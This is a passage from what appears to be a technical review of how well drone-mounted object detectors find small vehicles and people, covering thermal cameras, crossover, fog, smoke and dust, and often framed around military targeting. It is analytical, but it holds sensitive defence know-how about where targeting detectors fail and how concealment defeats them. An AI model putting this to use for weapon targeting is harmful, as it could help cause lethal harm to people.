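Other designs try to keep detail with less computation. *High-Frequency Semantics and Geometric Priors for End-to-End Detection Transformers* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined high-resolution grids with several other changes and gained 3.8 points of strict mAP on VisDrone with fewer parameters. *FBRT-YOLO* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) carries information about position from the network's early layers into the deeper ones. These improvements are useful, but they still depend on the image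 the network receives.

Cutting the frame into tiles avoids shrinking it first but multiplies the detector's work. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels needs at least six tiles of 640 by 640. YOLO11n could process about 20 such frames a second at the speed in the table, or about 6 at the speed in the LAF-YOLOv10 paper. The tiles also have to overlap so that a vehicle on a seam appears whole in at least one of them, which raises the number of tiles. The software must also merge duplicate boxes, and a detector that processes one tile at a time can't use the rest of the scene as context.

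Zhang and colleagues enlarge each tile as before but combine the results inside the network, which then makes a single set of predictions for the whole picture. They process only the most promising patches in detail, because doubling a picture's width and height multiplies the number of patches by four and the computation needed to compare every patch with every other by about 16.

Islam's detector works on a similar principle, using small patches where something stands out from its surroundings and larger ones elsewhere. With 40% of the usual number of patches, it scored 0.442 on VisDrone instead of 0.484, and the main part of the network used about a third of the usual computation. Covering low-contrast areas in less detail makes sense over city streets, which have a lot of empty road, but it could be a weakness against a vehicle painted to match the ground.

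### Using several frames

An object only a few pixels wide can be unrecognisable in a still image but stand out when it moves. TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the defence ministry, has built detectors that use this motion. *Exploiting Temporal Context for Tiny Object Detection* (2023) describes one that found moving objects as small as 4 by 4 pixels in video from fixed cameras.

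*Toward Versatile Small Object Detection with Temporal-YOLOv8* (2024) develops the method further. An ordinary detector has three input channels, for red, green and blue. The TNO researchers filled them with greyscale versions of three frames from different moments, which loses colour but adds no computation inside the network. Together with training changes designed for small objects, multi-frame input raised the mAP from 0.465 to 0.839 on TNO's own test set of 388 frames, which includes civilian and military objects.

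That score isn't comparable with the VisDrone figures. The researchers accepted any detection that overlapped the correct box by 1%, enlarged small boxes to at least 15 by 15 pixels, and ignored extra detections on the same object. These rules are reasonable for their purpose, which was to measure how well the software directs an operator's attention to part of the picture, but the score gives little idea of how precisely a drone could aim. TNO's collection also labels only moving objects. Parked vehicles are common targets, and they have no motion to detect.

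In video from a moving drone, the whole background moves as well, and trees and buildings shift against the ground behind them. Fokkinga, van Leeuwen and Kuijf address this problem in "Air-to-ground real-time temporal small object detection from a flying platform", published in SPIE's *Artificial Intelligence for Security and Defence Applications III* (2025). Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, cite it as showing that information from several frames can improve small-object detection in a military context, but give no figure for the gain. An abstract in SPIE's library describes a related TNO system that combines multi-frame detection with tiling. It runs on a Jetson AGX Orin and prioritises some tiles from four 4K video streams. The AGX Orin is a larger board than the Orin Nano, and LAF-YOLOv10 ran 2.7 times as fast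 on it.

Rain and snow also move between frames. Van Lier, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions* that the effect of rain and snow on multi-frame detectors had been largely unexplored.

### Slanting views and partial cover

When a drone flies low and looks ahead, objects in the same picture differ greatly in size and hide each other. A camera pointing straight down mostly avoids both problems. A car 50 m away is ten times as long in pixels as one 500 m away. When the camera looks 10 degrees below the horizontal, a hedge 3 m high hides the ground for 17 m behind it, but at 60 degrees it hides less than 2 m.

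VisDrone's labels record whether each object is partly hidden, but papers usually break down their scores by object size, not by occlusion or camera angle. AI-TOD's images are mostly taken from directly above, but comparing scores on the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of camera angle, because the objects and their sizes also differ.

*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled TNO test of how partial cover affects classification, rather than detection. The team collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 kinds of military vehicle, including the T-72 and Leopard 2 tanks. They tested versions of CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with written descriptions, while covering more and more of each picture with grey patterns. Some patterns were solid, such as wide vertical bars, and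 others were fine and scattered, such as streaks imitating rain.

One model with 320 million parameters identified the vehicle correctly in 81% of the uncovered pictures. Its accuracy fell to about 59% when bars hid about 80% of the picture, and to about 21% when scattered streaks hid the same share. Guessing would give 6%. Streaks interrupt every outline, while bars leave whole sections of a vehicle visible, so the share of a vehicle that is hidden is a poor guide to whether software can recognise it. Real foliage probably falls somewhere between bars and streaks.

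Smaller models were less accurate. Averaged over all levels of streaks, from none to complete cover, accuracy was about 31% for the smallest model in the main comparison (90 million parameters) and 61% for the largest (1.9 billion). Even the smallest has more than 30 times as many parameters as YOLO11n.

The study also found that retraining only the final layer of one model on the military pictures raised its accuracy on uncovered pictures from 56% to 88%, but lowered its robustness score under a snow-like pattern from 54% to 36%. That score is the average accuracy at all levels of cover divided by the accuracy with none. Multiplying the score by the accuracy on uncovered pictures gives an average of about 30% before retraining and 32% after, so retraining barely improved accuracy under cover, which a test on uncovered pictures alone would not have shown.

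These results come from about 30 test pictures per vehicle and one run of each test. Every picture contained one of the 18 vehicles, so the models never had to find a vehicle or decide that none was there.

There is less evidence on how foliage affects detectors. Yang and colleagues show a picture of a small drone flying behind branches and leaves. All five YOLO models they tested missed it, although these models found 84 to 88% of the drones in the full test set. Their own detector and two related ones found it. Faster R-CNN, an older design, also found it but reported many false drones among the leaves. This is a single picture, chosen by researchers presenting a new detector, and it shows an aircraft seen from the ground. It illustrates that detectors with good average results can still miss an object behind foliage, but it gives no failure rate for vehicles under trees.

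### What the photographs leave out

VisDrone mostly shows civilian streets in good light. It has a class for trucks but no separate one for military trucks, so a high score does not show that a detector can tell the two apart. The Temporal-YOLOv8 paper reports that VisDrone and similar collections have too few labelled objects under 100 pixels in area, even where such objects are visible in the footage. Their backgrounds contain almost no moving vegetation, and public collections rarely include wind and rain. As a result, the researchers say, models trained on public collections often do poorly in real use. In their own tests, a model trained on varied surroundings did better than models trained for a single type.

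Training and test pictures also resemble each other, since the same project collected both with similar cameras in similar places. Zhang and colleagues built a separate version of VisDrone to test detectors across different conditions, and report that their design generalised better than others. But all the pictures in that version come from VisDrone, so the test doesn't measure how well detectors would work in a new country or on a battlefield.

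Every picture in AI-TOD's second version also contains at least one labelled object, so precision measured on it can't be applied to a flight across farmland where targets are rare.

Finally, nobody in these pictures is trying to hide. Drivers leave their cars in the open, at the roadside or in marked bays, and pedestrians don't take cover when they hear a drone. Soldiers take cover and park their vehicles under branches or nets. The little evidence on partial cover suggests that compact detectors perform worst in those conditions.

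## Tests of thermal cameras at night, in smoke and at thermal crossover

An ordinary camera may record almost nothing at night, so the usual remedy is a thermal camera. Researchers have tested detectors on thermal images from drones for years, but few have measured how the results change through the day, and none appear to have published detection rates for targets in smoke.

A thermal image shows patches of warm and cool instead of colour, so paint, markings and most surface texture disappear. It also shows less fine detail of shape, because thermal sensors usually have fewer pixels than ordinary ones. People and running engines stand out clearly in darkness, but a warm patch with a rough outline could also be a cow or a sun-heated rock, and a car parked for hours can cool until it looks like the ground around it.

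### People and vehicles in the main datasets

*HIT-UAV* (Suo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is the main collection of only thermal pictures. It contains 2,898 pictures from a drone flying 60 to 130 m above schools, car parks, roads and playgrounds, by day and by night but never in rain. The camera cost about $8,000 and had 640 by 512 pixels and a 25 mm lens. If its pixels are 17 micrometres apart, as is common in such cameras, each one covers about 7 cm of ground from 100 m up, and a person half a metre wide spans about 7 pixels.

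YOLOv4, a full-sized detector, found 91% of the labelled objects in the test pictures, and 86% of its detections were correct. Its average precision was 0.90 for people and 0.93 for cars. YOLOv4-tiny, a compact version, scored 0.84 for cars but only 0.17 for people. It found 214 people, less than a tenth as many as the larger detector. Suo and colleagues attribute this to its weakness with small objects, and the compact version's score for people tended to fall as the drone climbed. Both detectors date from 2020, so a newer compact one would probably do better. The scores leave out objects that the annotators couldn't identify.

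Most researchers who need paired visible and thermal pictures of the same scene use DroneVehicle, which Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning*. About half of its 28,439 pairs were taken at night, including 8,493 in very dark places such as unlit roads. The classes cover cars, buses, vans and two kinds of goods vehicle, "truck" and "freight car", but not people.

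The table gives the average precision for each class at an overlap of 0.5. The first three columns come from Sun and colleagues, and the last from a much newer detector in *InfraNet* (2026).

| Class | Visible only | Thermal only | Both | Both, *InfraNet* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Bus | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Truck | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Freight car | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
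| Van | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

*ReDiffNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent mean, 0.853, which is almost the same as *InfraNet*'s. Its network has 10.5 million parameters and reached a precision of 82% and a recall of 81%.

Detectors perform almost perfectly on cars and buses in this benchmark. They do worse on vans and goods vehicles, partly because the collection has about 34 times as many cars as vans and because a van looks much like a car from above. Telling one goods vehicle from another is the benchmark's closest equivalent to telling a military lorry from a civilian one.

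Neither Sun and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues give separate scores for day and night, so readers can't work out a night-time error rate from their figures. Zhang and colleagues scored their detector against boxes that people had drawn on the thermal pictures. A vehicle that blended into the ground in those pictures may have no box, and a detector that missed it would lose no points. The benchmark could therefore hide failures caused by thermal crossover.

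*FoCal* (2026) describes a newer dataset, ATR-UMOD, that could support a proper comparison. It has 13,353 image pairs taken from heights of 80 to 300 m, at all hours, in all seasons and in various kinds of weather.

### From noon to after dark

Gallagher and Oughton (2022), in *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods*, compared visible-light and thermal cameras at different times of day. They trained one version of the detector YOLOv7 on visible-light pictures from drones, one on thermal pictures and one on equal blends of the two. The three versions scored 0.93, 0.91 and 0.87 respectively on still pictures taken by day. They then ran all three on new drone video from Virginia.

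At noon, 45 m above a highway, the thermal version found only about half as many cars as the visible one in some frames. Gallagher and Oughton blame low resolution and the warm asphalt. Just after sunset, with the road still warm, the thermal version found about a third of the cars seen from the front or back. The visible version found very few and detected many people who weren't there. When the drone turned to view the cars from the side, the blended version made almost five times as many detections as the thermal one.

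On a cold morning over a car park, the thermal version mostly found cars with a side facing the sun. From 45 m, the thermal and blended versions also found people the visible version missed. But from 76 m, the blended version repeatedly marked square cooling units on a shop roof as cars. In the sunset test, thermal and blended versions trained on less data had marked trees as cars.

These are descriptions of a few videos, without full counts. None of the training pictures were taken at night, so domain shift may explain part of the failure after sunset. Still, the detector's score of 0.91 on daytime stills was a poor guide to its later performance, when it missed two thirds of the cars.

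Hot ground also hides people from thermal cameras. In *Adapting astronomical source detection software to help detect animals in thermal images* (2017), the researchers pasted people and cows into thermal drone footage at hundreds of random positions and counted how many the software found. The detection rate varied by less than 5% across most of the picture but fell almost to zero close to roads, which were much hotter than the fields. *WiSARD* (2023), a dataset for wilderness search and rescue, includes a coastal scene in which a thermal detector missed people on rocks that a visible-light detector found easily. In another scene, only the thermal detector found a person partly hidden by vegetation.

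The morning seems to be the best time to look for people. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) reports that, on morning flights, automated detection from drones found 77%, 81% and 100% of the people. Around midday and for several hours afterwards, the ground can be close to body temperature. There were too few flights, and the sites differed too much, to isolate the effect of the time of day.

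Contrast can also reverse. In the *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024), bare ground is brighter than water at some times of day and darker at others, so morning pictures may show the opposite pattern to the afternoon pictures a detector was trained on. Varied training data helps. Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025), in *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, filmed inert landmines on the ground in Kansas after sunrise, at noon and before sunset, in January and in May. Detectors trained on the combined pictures did 1.8 to 9.6% better than those trained on one season.

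### Misses at thermal crossover

The clearest measurement of thermal crossover comes from a test with airborne drones as the targets. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained YOLOv8l, a fairly large detector, on 124,301 thermal frames and tested it on 70,214 others, using a dataset that labels which frames show crossover. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector missed 38% of the drones in frames without crossover and 65% in frames with it.

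Crossover affected more than half of the drones in the collection, so it was a common condition rather than a brief one occurring twice a day. The label is based on how a frame looks and doesn't record the time of day. Background and size also affected detection. The detector missed 12% of drones against water, 22% against sky and 68% in urban scenes, and it missed 71% of drones smaller than 8 by 8 pixels. Lenhard and colleagues warn that they can't fully separate these effects, so crossover may account for only part of the rise from 38% to 65%.

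False alarms were much rarer than misses. Overall, 3% of the detector's reports were wrong. This rose to 11% in front of buildings, where the detector mistook some aircraft for drones. The researchers did not count false alarms separately for thermal crossover.

The figures apply only roughly to targets on the ground. A lorry is larger than a small drone and has a hot engine, so it should often be easier to find, but a person lying on warm soil may not be. Even for drones in the air, results depend heavily on the pictures used. On a different collection, *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports a recall of 98.6% from infrared pictures alone.

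### Smoke

*SmokeSeer* (2025) describes a method that uses long-wave infrared to reconstruct scenes that fire smoke hides from an ordinary camera. Very close to the flames, however, the smoke is hot enough to show up in the thermal image. Reconstructing a scene is also a different task from recognising a target in it.

No published trial seems to count hits, misses and false alarms from a drone's thermal camera in either battlefield or fire smoke. Claims that drones can recognise targets through smoke therefore rest on physics and sample pictures. This evidence makes it plausible that a hot vehicle would remain visible through thin, cooled smoke, but it can't provide a recall figure for recognising the type of vehicle, and it doesn't apply to smoke screens made to block infrared. Burning wrecks and fresh craters would add other hot patches, and their effect on false alarms is also unknown.

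### Cheap cameras and better ones

Small drones carry uncooled long-wave cameras, which are lighter and cheaper but less sensitive than the cooled mid-wave cameras that larger systems can carry. According to Lenhard and colleagues, an uncooled sensor takes time to respond to a change in heat, so moving objects leave a trail. The camera also periodically closes a shutter to recalibrate, which briefly interrupts the picture. Cameras subject to export restrictions often run below 9 frames a second. HIT-UAV's video ran at 7 frames a second, so a drone flying at 30 km/h would move 1.2 m between frames.

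Thermal sensors record 12 to 16 bits per pixel, but the camera usually compresses this to the 256 levels of an ordinary image, adjusting the contrast to whatever is in view. In one sequence, the detector stopped finding a drone just as the contrast changed abruptly, although the drone remained visible. A fire entering the picture could plausibly cause a similar change.

A detector can become less accurate when the camera changes, even to another of the same general type. Lenhard and colleagues used recordings of the same flights from two uncooled cameras, one with 640 by 480 pixels and one with 1,024 by 768. A detector trained on the sharper camera scored 0.61 on pictures from the other, almost as well as one trained on that camera's own pictures. A detector trained on the less sharp camera scored only 0.46 on the sharper camera's pictures, compared with 0.69 for one trained on them. These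 scores use a lenient overlap threshold of 0.25. A detector trained on greyscale pictures also missed 99.9% of the drones in a collection with artificial colours, though the scenery and viewpoint differed too.

Changing the training pictures affected scores much more than changing the detector. On one collection, seven YOLO models trained on the same pictures scored from 0.65 to 0.76. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.75 when the model stayed the same and the training pictures changed.

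The cheapest cameras have far fewer pixels than those in most of these tests. Gallagher and colleagues used one with 336 by 256 pixels and a 45-degree lens in their landmine study. A drone would have to fly it at about 28 m to match the detail of HIT-UAV's camera at 100 m. Even with visible images blended in and the drone no higher than 30 m, detection accuracy was 62% for anti-tank mines and 19% for the smaller anti-personnel mines. HIT-UAV's scores for people therefore overstate how well a drone with such a camera would detect them from the same height.

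### Combining the two cameras

A drone with visible and thermal cameras can use the visible picture for shape and colour and the thermal one for warmth. The simplest way to fuse the pictures is to stack them into one four-channel image. Many recent detectors process each picture separately, then merge the results inside the network. Other systems run a complete detector on each picture and compare the resulting boxes.

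Combining thermal and visible images often gives a modest average gain when the network stays the same. In *SGLDet* (2026), stacking the two types of image from DroneVehicle raised the score by 0.011 over thermal alone and 0.021 over visible alone. In Sun and colleagues' older test, the gain over thermal alone was 0.05. Zhang and colleagues report a much larger advantage, 0.178, but the best thermal-only detector in their comparison dates from 2021, so much of that gap may come from better network design.

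An average over day and night can also hide when fusion helps. The visible picture contributes little in the dark, and the thermal one may contribute little at crossover, so a second camera matters most in the minority of cases where the first has failed. Gallagher and Oughton's blended detector had the lowest score of the three on daytime stills but the most detections in the side view after sunset. Fusion can also make detection worse. Sun and colleagues' score for cars fell from 0.89 to 0.88 with fusion, and they suspect that the step that removes duplicate boxes deleted some correct ones.

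### Misaligned pictures and failing sensors

Fusion inside the network works best when the same vehicle sits at the same place in both pictures. Vibration, lens distortion and differences in timing prevent this. If one camera fires 50 milliseconds after the other on a drone flying at 30 km/h, the drone moves 42 cm in between, which shifts the picture by about 6 pixels for HIT-UAV's camera at 100 m. A person in such a picture is about 7 pixels wide. Sun and colleagues lined up most of their pairs by correcting and cropping them, but a drone would have to do this in flight. *SFFR* (2025) describes a collection, DVTOD, that leaves its 2,179 pairs misaligned and includes people as well as cars and bicycles.

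*LER-YOLO* (Hou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by estimating which parts of the visible and thermal pictures can be trusted together. Its targets are drones in the air. Lenhard and colleagues judge the underlying thermal pictures to be mid-wave, so the thermal camera was probably cooled. The network first shifts information from the visible picture to fit the thermal one. It then gives each area a reliability value between 0 and 1 and uses these values to weight three branches, one relying mainly on the visible picture, one mainly on the thermal picture and one on both.

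LER-YOLO's average precision was 0.897 over three training runs. A version without its reliability weighting, which aligned the pictures but always combined them in the same way, scored 0.878. The thermal camera alone scored 0.812, so adding the visible pictures raised the score more than the weighting did. When the researchers shifted the visible pictures by 5 pixels, both fused versions scored 0.873, and at 40 pixels both scored 0.858. The weighting thus lost its advantage on this measure once the pictures were noticeably misaligned, although it kept a lead of 0.003 to 0.007 on the stricter average over ten overlap requirements.

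Other results in the paper make even the gain on aligned pictures doubtful. Without the reliability values, the three branches scored 0.892, which is within the variation between runs. In two further sets of runs, apparently with the same settings, the full system averaged 0.876 and 0.878, no better than fixed fusion. The weights also barely changed with the light. The thermal branch received 33.0% of the weight by day and 33.2% in the dark.

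ReDiffNet applies a similar idea to vehicles seen from drones. Zhang and colleagues degraded one picture in about 30% of the training pairs of visible and thermal pictures, and trained the network to favour the other. This raised the score from 0.831 to 0.853. In tests, cutting the visible picture to 30% of its brightness, or the thermal picture to 40% of its contrast, lowered the score by about 0.024. However, the network had trained on similar damage, and the tests did not include reversed thermal contrast or the complete loss of a picture.

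Comparing the boxes that separate detectors produce is a more natural way to handle a failed camera, since each detector can still work alone. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone-mounted system that does this with three sensors, one of them thermal. The system tolerates limited misalignment and can run with only some of its sensors. It needs a separate detector for each sensor, and the drone carried the larger Jetson AGX Orin board to run them.

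## Experiments with ordinary cameras in fog, rain, snow, dust and smoke

To measure how weather affects a detector, researchers need pictures of the same scene with and without the weather. Such pairs are rare, so most researchers add weather to clear pictures by computer. The boxes that people drew around objects in the clear pictures then stay correct. Researchers simulate fog with Koschmieder's law, under which each pixel keeps a fraction of its own light and gets the rest from a uniform grey.

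### Fog in controlled steps

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten levels of fog to colour video of drones in flight. The cameras pointed up from the ground, so the results apply only loosely to a drone searching for vehicles. The researchers trained one version of the detector YOLOv5m on clear pictures and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones, then tested both on 91 separate videos. The table gives averages over three training runs.

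| Fog level | Recall, clear-trained | Precision, clear-trained | Recall, fog-trained | Precision, fog-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 74.5% | 86.6% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
| 3 | 38.2% | 72.7% | 81.6% | 92.6% |
| 5 | 18.7% | 32.0% | 76.0% | 90.0% |
| 7 | 4.2% | 18.1% | 65.3% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.5% | 25.1% | 51.7% |

The clear-trained version's strict mAP fell from 0.567 in clear air to 0.022 at the tenth level. About a third of that drop occurred by the first level and more than 90% by the sixth. The researchers conclude that detectors lose most of their reliability in light to moderate fog.

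The fog formula suggests that even the first level is thick. If the fog was added to full-size frames, a drone in the centre of the picture kept about 11% of its contrast at the first level and 0.2% at the tenth. The step from no fog to the first level is therefore much larger than any later one, which partly explains the steep early loss. At the tenth level, a black drone in the centre would differ from a white sky by less than one unit on the 256-value brightness scale. The drones that the fog-trained version still found at that level must have been nearer the edges, where the formula adds less fog.

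The formula uses distance from the centre of the picture as a stand-in for distance from the camera, but the researchers acknowledge that the two are almost unrelated in this footage. When they spread the fog evenly instead, the version trained on clear images scored 0.492 at the first level and 0.114 at the tenth, a gentler decline with a similar shape. The uneven fog also makes it unclear whether small targets are affected most. Scores fell by 96.0% for small drones and 97.5% for large ones, but the large ones were more often in the thickest fog.

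Training on fog lowered mAP in clear air by 9%, from 0.567 to 0.515. Recall fell by only 2.3 points, but the share of reports that were false rose from 2.9% to 5.4%, which would matter more in a weapon than one would expect from the modest fall in mAP.

### Haze, rain, snow, dust and smoke from above

In *HazyDet*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 11,600 pictures looking down from a drone, with 383,000 labelled vehicles. They added artificial haze to 11,000 of the pictures, using an estimate of the distance to each point in the scene, and took the other 600 in real fog over towns, countryside and coast.

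The researchers' own detector had the best mAP, 0.520 in artificial haze and 0.387 in real haze, after training on both. The score for cars was only slightly lower in real haze, at 0.550 compared with 0.605, but trucks fell from 0.340 to 0.219 and buses from 0.619 to 0.392. A shortage of examples may explain part of the difference, because the real training pictures contained about 13,000 cars but only 347 trucks. An average dominated by cars would hide the weakness on trucks, the class closest to a military target.

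*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) covers other kinds of weather. It applied nine artificial conditions, each at three strengths, to two collections of pictures from search-and-rescue drones. SARD shows actors playing injured or lost people, filmed from fairly low, and HERIDAL shows people in wilderness from higher up. The researchers set the confidence threshold of each of three detectors on clear pictures and then left it alone, as an operator would have to in flight. The table shows the share of people that one detector, YOLOv11, found under six of the conditions at their greatest strength.

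| Condition | SARD | HERIDAL |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 89.1% | 76.9% |
| Rain | 85.5% | 5.6% |
| Camera shake from wind | 47.8% | 0.3% |
| Sun glare on water | 66.6% | 65.3% |
| Grey smoke | 39.1% | 40.7% |
| Haze lit by fire | 9.9% | 14.5% |
| Brown dust | 5.8% | 10.4% |

Rain looks harmless in the SARD column and ruinous in the HERIDAL column, mainly because of how the researchers drew it. They scaled the streaks to the size of the picture, so a streak was about 19 pixels long in SARD and 120 in HERIDAL. Most people in both collections measure between 32 and 96 pixels, so a HERIDAL streak can cut across a person's whole outline. The blur added with the rain was also six times as wide in HERIDAL. Neither column's figure is a reliable estimate for a real storm. The test also left out the drops that real rain leaves on the lens, which can obscure the same part of the picture for many frames.

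In a test by Munir and colleagues, cited by Levy Birkental and colleagues, YOLOv5m's mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.956 to 0.479 in torrential artificial rain and to 0.219 with heavy motion blur.

Smoke and dust hide parts of the target, and the hidden parts change from second to second as the cloud moves. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's test, the smoke and dust let through almost the same share of light, about a quarter, and left almost the same overall contrast. Yet YOLOv11 found almost seven times as many people in SARD through smoke as through dust. The dust was browner, patchier and grainier, but the test doesn't show which of these differences made people harder to detect. Colour may be one cause, since the detector also missed nine people in ten through the firelit haze, which let through more than half the light. If so, visibility in metres is a poor guide to how well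 a detector will work near burning vehicles or over a dry field.

The US Army has filmed real smoke from a drone. *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (Narayanan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes flights at 15 to 50 m over civilian vehicles, mannequins and barriers, while military generators produced smoke from fog oil. The share of light passing through the smoke, measured by lasers on the ground, fell from 100% to below 1%. On 119 smoky test pictures, four detectors detected vehicles with an average precision of 0.50 to 0.69, at an overlap threshold of 0.5. These figures combine all smoke densities, and there is no clear-air score to compare them with, so it is unclear how much of the error the smoke caused. The smoke was also mostly around the corners of the pictures. The drone also carried a thermal camera, but the published scores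 cover only the visible-light pictures.

Snow changes the background and covers the edges that separate a vehicle from it. A white car on fresh snow has little contrast even in perfect visibility, and patchy snow produces many dark shapes about the size of a car. The main source of real pictures is *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (2023), which describes itself as the first study of vehicle detection in snow with real drone images. It includes falling snow under cloud, patchy snow in poor light and fresh snow in bright sun. *Vehicle Detection Performance in Nordic Region* (2024) counts 26,313 cars in 8,450 frames, filmed from 120 to 250 m over northern Sweden. Because the footage comes from varied settings, it can't isolate the effect of snow as the fog experiments isolate the effect of fog.

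### Missed targets, false alarms and confidence scores

Fog makes detectors miss drones far more consistently than it makes them raise false alarms. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) added five levels of fog to pictures of drones against the sky and tested three sizes of YOLO11. For detectors trained on clear pictures, recall dropped sharply as the fog thickened, while precision varied but stayed fairly high.

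Levy Birkental and colleagues' detector, trained on clear images, missed more drones and raised more false alarms in fog. Its recall and precision imply about 3 false alarms for every 100 drones present in clear air, 14 at the third fog level, 71 at the fourth and 11 at the tenth. Misses per 100 drones rose from 8 in clear air to 99 at the tenth level. The jump in false alarms at the fourth level may be an artefact, because Ultralytics software uses the confidence threshold that gives the best F1 score, and that threshold can change between levels. But when the researchers fixed the threshold at 0.25, the share of detections that were false also rose steadily with fog.

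Glare is the clearest example of weather causing false alarms. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's test on SARD, strong reflections from water raised the false alarms of an older detector, Faster R-CNN, from 33 to 655 and cut its precision from 97% to 51%. Wet roads and flooded fields could have a similar effect after rain.

The misses are harder for an operator to notice. The boxes that the detector still draws in fog or smoke mostly fit the target well, so the operator sees no sign that it is failing. A screen with no boxes could mean that nobody is there or that the detector has missed them.

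Confidence scores often fall with accuracy, but not for every detector. By the fifth fog level, the clear-trained YOLOv5m made almost no correct detections with high confidence. The fog-trained version gave many of its correct detections a score of about 0.8 at every level, even when it missed three drones in four. A high score on one object is therefore little evidence that the detector has found the others.

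Detectors box some of the targets they miss but score them below the threshold. In heavy smoke on SARD, YOLOv11 found 39% of people at its fixed threshold, but its average precision was 0.573. Average precision can't exceed the largest share of targets found at any threshold, so YOLOv11 must have boxed at least 57% of the people. A lower threshold would recover some of those it missed but add false alarms. In heavy dust, average precision was only 0.114, so a lower threshold would recover few people without adding many false alarms.

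*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured calibration on road scenes as the average gap between a detector's confidence and how often it was right. The gap stayed small for the YOLO models in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For Faster R-CNN it grew from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and for the worst detector it grew from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. But calibration covers only the boxes a detector draws, so even a well-calibrated detector can miss most of the targets in fog.

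### Training on artificial weather, and its value in real weather

Training with foggy pictures works very well on artificial fog. In Levy Birkental and colleagues' experiment, it raised strict mAP at the fifth of ten fog levels from 0.088 to 0.408. But they made the training and test fog with the same formula at the same levels, so part of the gain could come from learning what that formula's fog looks like.

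Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, used road scenes to test whether training on artificial fog helps detectors in real fog. They trained detectors on 270,000 pictures, either clear or with artificial fog, and ran them on 1,140 pictures taken in real fog. The detector trained on clear pictures scored 0.065, compared with 0.063 for the one trained on a single density of fog and 0.059 for the one trained on mixed densities. A different fog formula also gave no improvement, with clear-trained and fog-trained detectors both scoring 0.060.

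All these scores are very low, partly because the real pictures came from another region. With scores this low, a small benefit from fog training could go unnoticed. The test is severe but realistic for a drone sent somewhere its developers have never filmed.

The same researchers asked 22 people to compare their artificial fog with an older kind, and the participants chose the new fog 93% of the time. But it was no better than the older kind for training a detector, so fog that looks convincing to people may still lack the features that affect a detector.

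*HazyDet* shows a similar gap in pictures taken from the air. A detector called VFNet, trained on artificial haze alone, scored 0.495 in artificial haze and 0.256 in real haze. Further training on 400 real hazy pictures raised its real-haze score to 0.356. Scores in artificial haze were a poor guide to scores in real haze, but they were more useful for choosing between detectors, since the top two were the same in both.

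Artificial weather may also help as a first stage of training. When Mohamed and Huang trained a model on real fog pictures alone, it scored 0.255 on real fog. Starting with artificial fog raised the score to between 0.259 and 0.279, depending on the type of artificial fog. Scores varied by about 0.01 between repeated runs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

The results for darkness are worse. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 on artificially darkened pictures, which raised its recall from zero to 19% at a darker level not included in its training. On 300 real night pictures from VisDrone, the same training raised the number of people found from 2 to 4 out of 759. Those pictures show lit city streets instead of open country, so darkness accounts for only part of the failure. Matched drone tests comparing artificial with real rain, snow and dust are hard to find.

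### Cleaning the picture first

Dehazing software is meant to restore a clear picture before the detector processes it. Feng and colleagues tested nine such programs with a Faster R-CNN detector trained only on clear pictures. Without dehazing, the detector scored 0.395 in artificial haze and 0.215 in real haze. The best program raised those scores by 0.053 and 0.027. Three of the nine lowered the score in real haze, including one that had raised it by 0.045 in artificial haze. Training on hazy pictures helped far more than dehazing. The same type of detector scored 0.334 in real haze after training on artificial and then real hazy pictures.

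Cleaning the pictures worked better with the Army's smoke. Narayanan and colleagues' best program raised Faster R-CNN's average precision from 0.553 to 0.731, but YOLOX's only from 0.499 to 0.515. They had also trained the detectors on cleaned pictures, and all the pictures came from one test site. A detector on a drone over unfamiliar ground would have neither advantage.

Pouladi and colleagues also measured the effect on tracking. Their score is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false alarms and swapped identities) to drones present. In one video, the smallest YOLO11 model trained on clear images scored 1.0 in clear air, 0.27 in moderate fog and 0.99 after the foggy images were cleaned.

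In the thickest fog, the medium-sized model found nothing in that video and scored 0. After cleaning, it scored −0.58. Misses alone can't push the score below zero, so cleaning produced at least 58 false alarms or swapped identities for every 100 drones present, which for a weapon is worse than finding nothing.

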